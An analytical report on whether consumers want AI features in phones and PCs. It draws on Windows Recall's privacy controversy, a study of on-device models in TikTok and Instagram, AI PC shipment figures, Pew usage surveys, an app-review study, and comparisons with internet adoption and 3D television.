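Recall reached Copilot+ PCs in April 2025 as an optional feature. That month the University of Pennsylvania's security office warned that it posed "substantial and unacceptable security, legality, and privacy challenges", according to GeekWire's *One year after its rocky launch, Microsoft's Windows Recall still raises security* (2026). A year later Hagenah released a second tool, which needs no administrator rights and copies the screenshots after they leave the protected area to be shown to the owner. "The vault is real, but the trust boundary ends too early," Hagenah said in PC Gamer's *Cybersecurity experts raise the alarm over Windows Recall again*.

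Microsoft replied that this was not a vulnerability. The redesign seems much safer than the original, since the stored screenshots are now encrypted and the owner has to sign in before anything can be copied. But Recall has to show its screenshots to be useful, and malware running in the owner's account may be able to take them at that point.

As of April 2026, fewer than 10% of Windows 11 computers could run Recall, according to GeekWire. Microsoft has since been testing a separate, more modest app called Context Vault. TechRadar's *Literally never in my life wanted a tool like Recall* reported in October that the app would offer a similar search, but only of material that people add themselves, and that it takes no automatic screenshots. Even so, the first reactions were mostly negative. Windows Central, quoted in Slashdot's *Is Microsoft Quietly Killing Off Its 'Copilot+ PC' Brand?* (2026),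 wrote that Recall's bad start had tarnished the Copilot+ PC name, which may have hurt sales efforts too.

### How people react to local models

Most people never see what a local model infers about them. In *Impressively Scary* (2025), West, Cagiltay and colleagues extracted two working models from the Android versions of TikTok and Instagram and showed them to 21 American adults in the summer of 2024. Both models ran on the phone. TikTok's model estimated a person's age and gender from the camera image whenever the app's camera was open, even if the person recorded nothing. Instagram's model scored a photo against more than 500 concepts as soon as someone selected it for a video post, whether or not they uploaded it.

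The participants tried the models on themselves, and many were uneasy. TikTok's model bothered them more because it gave no sign that it was running. One man realised he had used the phone in the shower. The researchers did not know what the apps did with the results, and told the participants so.

Eleven people commented on whether local processing made a difference. Five thought it improved matters, and one of them said it made the practice seem "a little less malicious". The other six did not change their minds. People distrusted the companies rather than the models. One would not have believed TikTok or Instagram even if they had promised that the data stayed on the phone, because they need to know about users to sell advertising. Some of those who were reassured were relying on the law to keep the companies honest.

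In a follow-up survey two weeks after the last interview, 8 of the 17 respondents said they had changed their behaviour. West and colleagues recruited through a university mailing list, and 12 of the 21 participants had postgraduate degrees, so the results are weak evidence about the public. People may also be more willing to believe phone makers than social media companies, since phone makers earn much of their money from selling devices. Still, the interviews show why a truthful promise of local processing can fail to reassure users, who cannot see where their data goes and so have to trust the company making the promise.

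### The case for local processing

Apple's best argument is that breaking into a phone exposes one person's messages, while breaking into an ordinary cloud service may expose everyone's. Apple adds that researchers can inspect a phone's hardware and software, and that the company keeps no special access to a phone after selling it. Wang and colleagues also list a lower risk of data breaches among the advantages of local models.

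Local processing also keeps the company's employees from reading a request, unless the user sends it to them in a report or as feedback. This matters because human review was the practice Zou's participants would have paid the most to avoid.

A defender of local processing can accept every failure Chung and Badhe list and reply that each can also happen in the cloud, where the company's staff and servers add further risks. If the feature, the data and the retention time are the same, a local model on a well-secured phone is more private than an ordinary cloud server. Recall supports this argument as much as it undermines it, since sending everyone's screenshots to Microsoft would surely have been worse.

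But the comparison between local and cloud processing holds only if the feature stays the same. Few people would agree to send a company a picture of their screen every few seconds. Because the pictures stayed on the computer, Microsoft could offer Recall, which recorded far more than most cloud services ask for, and this extra collection offset some of the privacy gained from local processing. The changes that addressed the objections most directly reduced collection. Recall stayed off unless the owner turned it on, and Context Vault did not take automatic screenshots.

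The number of opposed consumers a local model would win over depends on what they mean by privacy. Processing on the device works well for someone who fears that a company's staff will read their messages or that criminals will break into its servers. It does much less for someone who shares a computer with a controlling partner, or who doesn't believe the company. Circana did not report which of these worries the 59% had.

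## What people buy, use and switch off

Most of the evidence so far comes from surveys. Sales figures and user counts come closer to recording what people do, though someone can buy a laptop with AI without wanting the AI, or use an AI feature without noticing.

### AI PCs: a growing share of a shrinking market

In August 2025 the research firm Gartner (2025) estimated that AI PCs had made up 15.6% of the PCs shipped worldwide in 2024. It expected their share to reach 31% in 2025 and 54.7% in 2026. By February, Gartner (2026) no longer expected AI PCs to reach half of shipments until 2028, because they were becoming more expensive. At HP, AI PCs already made up nearly 60% of PCs shipped in the three months to 31 October, according to Xinhua's *HP quarterly revenue rises 9.3 pct, profit falls* (2026).

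A high share of sales for AI PCs does not prove that buyers want AI. Suppose that 60% of the laptop models on offer are AI PCs, which have an NPU, and that people choose entirely on price, screen and battery life. If the AI PCs are otherwise no better or worse, they will make up about 60% of sales even though nobody wanted an NPU. Sales would be evidence of demand if AI PCs' share exceeded their share of the models on offer, or if people paid extra for an NPU in an otherwise identical laptop. HP's and Gartner's figures include neither comparison.

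A shortage of memory chips has also pushed up AI PCs' share this year. AI data centres have bought so many chips that manufacturers struggle to get them. PC makers have put the memory they can get into their more expensive models, particularly AI PCs, according to TechSpot's *PC shipments are falling, but manufacturers are making more money* (2026).

According to HP's own figures, its PC shipments fell 29% over the year. For every 100 PCs it shipped in the same quarter of 2025, it shipped 71 this time, of which about 43 were AI PCs. If HP's AI share a year ago was 31%, Gartner's estimate for the whole market, then AI PCs rose from 31 to 43 while other PCs fell from 69 to 28. On that assumption, HP shipped more AI PCs, but their share would have risen only to about 38% if shipments of other PCs had held steady. The rest of the increase came from the drop in shipments of other PCs.

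HP's executives credit demand. In *HP's AI PC, Memory, New CEO Updates* (Alspach, 2026), interim chief executive Bruce Broussard says customers want to run AI on their own machines because of the cost of cloud AI, security, and delays in getting an answer. He had heard these reasons from company executives, and they make sense for a firm with thousands of staff and confidential files, but they are much weaker evidence of what households want. HP's revenue from business PCs rose 23% over the year, while its revenue from consumer PCs fell 7%.

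A UBS analyst cited by TechSpot estimates that businesses buy about three-quarters of all PCs sold. The AI share of the PC market therefore mostly reflects what employers buy for their staff, whereas Circana asked people what they wanted in their own devices.

### Dell's remark at CES

Dell has been much less enthusiastic about consumer demand for AI. Before CES, the technology trade show held in Las Vegas each January, it briefed journalists on its new computers and hardly mentioned AI. PC Gamer's *Dell's CES 2026 chat was the most pleasingly un-AI briefing I've had* quotes Kevin Terwilliger, Dell's head of product, as saying the company had learned over the past year that consumers are "not buying based on AI". He added that AI probably confuses them more than it helps. Jeff Clarke, the chief operating officer, spoke of an "un-met promise of AI". *Dell*, an article by heise online, which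 also attended the briefing, confirms Terwilliger's remark and adds that Dell was the only big PC maker to break with the trend.

Dell's remark deserves more weight than most executives' comments on demand, because Dell had spent the previous year promoting AI PCs and was admitting that its pitch had not worked on consumers. But Dell gave no figures, and a company announcing new marketing has a reason to say that its old marketing failed.

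Terwilliger's remark, like CNET's question about upgrading, was about what makes people buy, so it is compatible with the wider interest in AI that Circana found. It doesn't contradict HP either, since Broussard was describing companies and Terwilliger was describing consumers. The comment about confusion may also be compatible with Circana's finding that only 15% of opposed consumers said AI sounded complicated, because a shopper can be confused about what an "AI PC" is for without expecting it to be hard to use.

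Every product Dell announced that day had an NPU. If those laptops sell well, the market share of AI PCs will rise, even though Dell believes consumers are choosing them for reasons other than AI.

### Higher prices, with or without AI

Of the consumers Circana found opposed to AI in their devices, 43% were unwilling to pay more for it, but almost all devices have since become more expensive. In February, Gartner expected average prices in 2026 to rise 17% for PCs and 13% for smartphones. Another research firm, IDC, forecast after the first quarter that PC prices would rise 18.3%, and by September it expected 20%. The outlook for phones worsened more, and IDC's *Smartphone Shipments Set for Record 16.7% Drop in 2026* (Popal, Jeronimo and Reith, 2026) forecasts a rise of 27.6%, to an average of $581.

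IDC's latest forecast is that the average phone price will rise another 16.5% in 2027, to $682, according to *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more* (Gangwar, 2026). On these figures, the average was about $455 in 2025, so it would rise by half in two years.

The average price of devices can rise faster than individual prices when cheap models disappear. If a shop sells two phones at $200 and two at $800, the average is $500. If it can no longer get one of the cheap phones, the average rises to $600. Something like this is happening, because makers earn little on cheap devices and cannot absorb the cost of memory. Gartner expects PCs under $500 to disappear by 2028. Martindale (2026) reports in *U.S PC shipments drop 7%, market isn't expected to bounce back* that US PC shipments had fallen 7% by the summer, with budget models affected most.

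At the start of HP's last financial year, memory and storage made up 15% to 18% of the cost of a PC's materials. By the final quarter, their share was close to 40%, Alspach reports.

Little of this added cost is for AI features themselves, since laptops without AI need memory too. But running a model on the device takes extra memory, which the shortage has made more expensive. None of these forecasts separates the cost of AI features from the rest. Buyers who don't want AI still pay for it indirectly, because AI data centres caused much of the shortage.

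Smartphone shipments fell a record 22% in the third quarter of this year, according to IDC's *Global Smartphone Shipments Drop Record High of 22% in Q3 2026* (2026), and PC shipments fell 20.1%, according to IDC's *PC Market Woes Continue* (2026). IDC blames memory costs for the fall in phones. It attributes the fall in PCs to short supply, high prices and shops having stocked up early in the year to beat the price rises. Given these causes, the fall in sales should not be read as a rejection of AI.

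Many people are putting off buying a new PC, and Gartner expects consumers to keep their PCs 20% longer by the end of 2026. Some may be keeping an old laptop because they do not want Copilot, but the sales figures do not separate them from people who are short of money. Circana probably ran its survey before most of these price increases, so more people may now be unwilling to pay extra for AI.

### How many people use AI

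Use has grown even as devices have become more expensive. The Pew survey by Gottfried and colleagues measured several kinds of use and ownership in February 2026.

| What US adults reported | Share |
|---|---|
| Read AI summaries in search results | 60% |
| Use any AI chatbot | 49% |
| Use ChatGPT | 44% |
| Have a smart speaker | 35% |
| Use Gemini, Google's chatbot | 24% |
| Have a doorbell that uses AI | 18% |
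| Use Microsoft's Copilot | 17% |
| Use Meta AI | 14% |
| Have a vacuum cleaner that uses AI | 13% |
| Have a thermostat that uses AI | 11% |

In August 2024, 33% of adults had used a chatbot. Pew changed its question from "Have you ever used" to "Do you ever use" before the 2026 survey. Someone who tried ChatGPT once and gave up would say yes to the first question but probably no to the second, so the change should have lowered the 2026 figure. The true growth may be more than 16 points.

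Pew also found a similar rise in the share of adults who think they interact with AI at least several times a day, from 22% in February 2024 to 27% that August, 31% in June 2025 and 36% in February 2026. Pew asked for "just your impression", so part of the rise may come from people noticing AI they were already using.

Chatbot use is fairly good evidence that people find AI useful for something, because they have to open a chatbot and type a question, but it doesn't mean they like it. Among chatbot users, 36% enjoyed using them a great deal or a fair amount, while 25% enjoyed it not too much or not at all. 38% of employed adults use chatbots for work, and some of them may do so because their job requires it.

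Some people also use AI despite worrying about privacy. In the same survey, 71% of adults expected AI to make their personal information less secure. Since 49% use chatbots, at least 20% of adults must use them while expecting this. Some of the people who told Circana that privacy put them off AI in their devices may also use it if a feature is useful enough.

The 60% who read AI search summaries are weaker evidence of demand, because search engines put the summary at the top of the page whether or not anyone asked for it. A person looking for a bus timetable may read it only because it comes first. At least 11% of adults read these summaries but use no chatbot, and 10% were not sure whether they had ever read one.

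Pew's figures for individual chatbots give the best idea of how many people use the assistants that come with their devices. Copilot comes with Windows, yet only 17% of adults use it. Google offers Gemini on Android phones, and 24% use it. Far more people use ChatGPT, which most of them had to find for themselves. Putting an assistant on a device does not guarantee that people will use it. The Copilot and Gemini figures may also include people who use them in a browser or at work. Pew's list did not include Siri or Alexa.

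Owning a smart speaker is weaker evidence of current use, because the 35% who own one include people who don't use it. With smart doorbells and vacuum cleaners, owners may not know whether their device has AI. Even after Pew explained what AI does in these products, 4% of doorbell owners did not know whether theirs had it.

This evidence doesn't show that the consumers who told Circana they don't want AI use it anyway. They make up about 30% of adults, and 51% of adults don't use chatbots, so all of them could be non-users. To find out, researchers would have to ask the same people what they want and what they use.

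### Whether app users notice the AI

People can also say they want no AI on their phone while using several apps that contain it. In *The AI Invisibility Effect*, Kraishan (2026) looked for signs of this in 1,484,633 reviews of 422 popular free apps, written between January 2024 and January 2025. Kraishan identified 200 apps with AI features and matched them with 222 that showed no evidence of them. A program then searched the reviews for 74 AI-related terms, such as "machine learning" and "smart reply".

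Only 11.9% of the reviews mentioned AI, and among reviews of the AI apps the share was 23.7%. Kraishan concludes that AI often works without users being aware of it. That may well be true, but the lack of a mention in a review is weak evidence for it. Someone who writes "great app, saves me hours" about ChatGPT surely knows that it is AI. AI-app reviewers who didn't mention AI may have cared more about something else, such as the price or a bug.

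The AI apps averaged 3.28 stars out of 5, compared with 3.87 for the others. The difference is 0.40 standard deviations, between a small and a medium effect. Kraishan then estimated the effect of AI on an app's rating while controlling for other factors.

| What the estimate takes into account | Effect of having AI |
|---|---|
| Nothing else | −0.59 stars |
| Whether the review mentions AI | −0.48 stars |
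| Mentions of AI, the phone platform, the length of the review and the number of reviews | +0.41 stars |

Kraishan interprets the effect's change from negative to positive as a sign that the low ratings come mainly from people who notice the AI and criticise it, rather than from the AI itself. But adjusting for mentions alone made only a small difference, and the effect became positive only when the estimate also included the other three factors.

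Controlling for mentions of AI would be misleading even if it had reversed the sign, since people mention AI partly because the app has it. Suppose an app averages 4 stars, then adds an AI feature that annoys a quarter of its users. Those users complain about the AI and give 2 stars, while the rest still give 4, so the average falls to 3.5. The feature caused the whole fall, but a researcher who compared only the reviews that don't mention AI would find an average of 4 both before and after, as if the feature had done no harm.

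Review length may have the same problem, since annoyed people often write more. Reviews of AI apps averaged 52 words, about ten more than reviews of the other apps.

Some of the paper's numbers also conflict. Kraishan reports collecting at most 1,000 reviews per app, but the paper gives an average of 3,518. The limit would allow no more than 422,000 reviews in total, or 844,000 if it applied separately to iPhone and Android, and the paper's total is far higher.

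A more serious problem is that the ratings are inconsistent. Kraishan also breaks down 200,000 of the reviews by type of app, and here the AI apps average about 3.71 stars and the others 3.30, the opposite of the main result. The gap of 0.41 stars is the same size as the positive effect in the last row of the table above. This may be a coincidence, but the sign may have changed because Kraishan analysed a different selection of reviews, not because of the controls. Until someone explains the discrepancy, the study is poor evidence that people rate AI apps lower, or that they would rate them higher if they did not notice the AI.

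The complaints are more useful because the reviewers wrote them unprompted rather than picking them from a list. Among the reviews that raised a concern about AI, 34.8% mentioned privacy, 22.1% errors, 18.9% cost and 11.3% complexity. Privacy, cost and complexity come in the same order in Circana's survey. Circana's release does not mention errors, but Pew's non-users of chatbots often cited them too. We cannot tell from the reviews how many people see no need for AI, because those people would rarely install an AI app.

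### Off switches and defaults

People can sometimes turn off AI on devices they already own, and makers have given them more ways to do so. Microsoft now lets users reassign the Copilot key and leaves Recall off by default. In February 2026 Mozilla added a switch to Firefox that blocks all the browser's generative AI features, including future ones. Many users had objected to Mozilla's plans to build more AI into the browser.

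In January 2025, Apple suspended AI summaries of news notifications on the iPhone after the BBC complained that one of them had put a false headline under the BBC's name. Apple left its other AI features in place.

Companies seem to take complaints seriously, but it is unclear how many people wanted the new switches. A few determined users can fill a forum, and adding a switch may be the easiest way to satisfy them. None of these companies appears to have published how many people use the switches.

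Such a count would be valuable, but its meaning would depend on the feature's default setting. If a feature is on by default, the number of people who turn it off is a minimum for how many do not want it, because some of those who leave it on may never have noticed it. If the feature is off by default, as Recall is, the number who turn it on is a minimum for how many want it.

A phone maker could learn more by randomly shipping some phones with an AI feature on and others with it off, then counting how many owners change the setting. If 10% of the first group turn it off and 15% of the second turn it on, most owners probably do not care enough either way to change it. The same might be true of many people who told Circana they were not interested, since saying so took no effort.

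### Whether "I don't need it" lasts

People who see no need for AI today may find a use for it later, as many did with the internet. In 2000, about half of American adults were offline, and Pew found that 57% of them, more than a quarter of all adults, did not plan to go online. By 2013 only 15% of adults were offline, and the share has since fallen to about 5%.

Pew surveyed different people each time, so these figures don't show how many individuals changed their minds. Some people who had no plans to go online in 2000 later did so. Others died, and younger adults who had grown up with the internet took their place. The refusal Pew recorded in 2000 was a poor guide to how many people would be offline 13 years later.

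Lack of need remained a common reason for staying offline even as the number of people offline fell. In 2013, 34% of those still offline said that the internet was not relevant to them, slightly more than said it was too hard to use. Similarly, opposition to AI in devices could fall from 35% of aware adults to 10% while two-thirds of those opposed still say that their devices already do what they need. How common a reason is among people who refuse a technology does not show whether their number is growing or shrinking.

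The internet also became harder to avoid. Employers began to take job applications online and banks closed branches, so people who had managed without the internet came to need it. An AI tool that removes strangers from photographs seems unlikely to become necessary in this way. An AI assistant that deals with companies on its owner's behalf might, if companies came to expect customers to have one.

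Manufacturers began promoting 3D television heavily in 2010 and built it into many of their better sets. A lot of people bought those sets because they wanted a good television, so sales at the time could have been mistaken for demand for 3D. Watching in 3D usually required special glasses, and there was not much to watch. Samsung dropped the feature in 2016, and LG and Sony followed in 2017. LG told CNET that 3D was not a key factor when people chose a television, and Terwilliger said almost the same about AI in laptops.

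AI in devices has something in common with both. Like 3D, it often comes with a product that people buy for other reasons. But makers can improve an AI feature after they sell the device, whereas a software update could not remove the need for 3D glasses. About half of American adults also already use chatbots by choice, so there is demand for AI beyond the features built into devices.

The internet's success and 3D television's failure are easy to pick as examples with hindsight, so neither can show what will happen with AI in devices. People will think of whichever one fits what they already expect. The comparison also treats AI in devices as one technology, when a phone may have a dozen AI features that do quite different things. Call translation could become as ordinary as the camera even if hardly anyone asks their phone to draw a picture.
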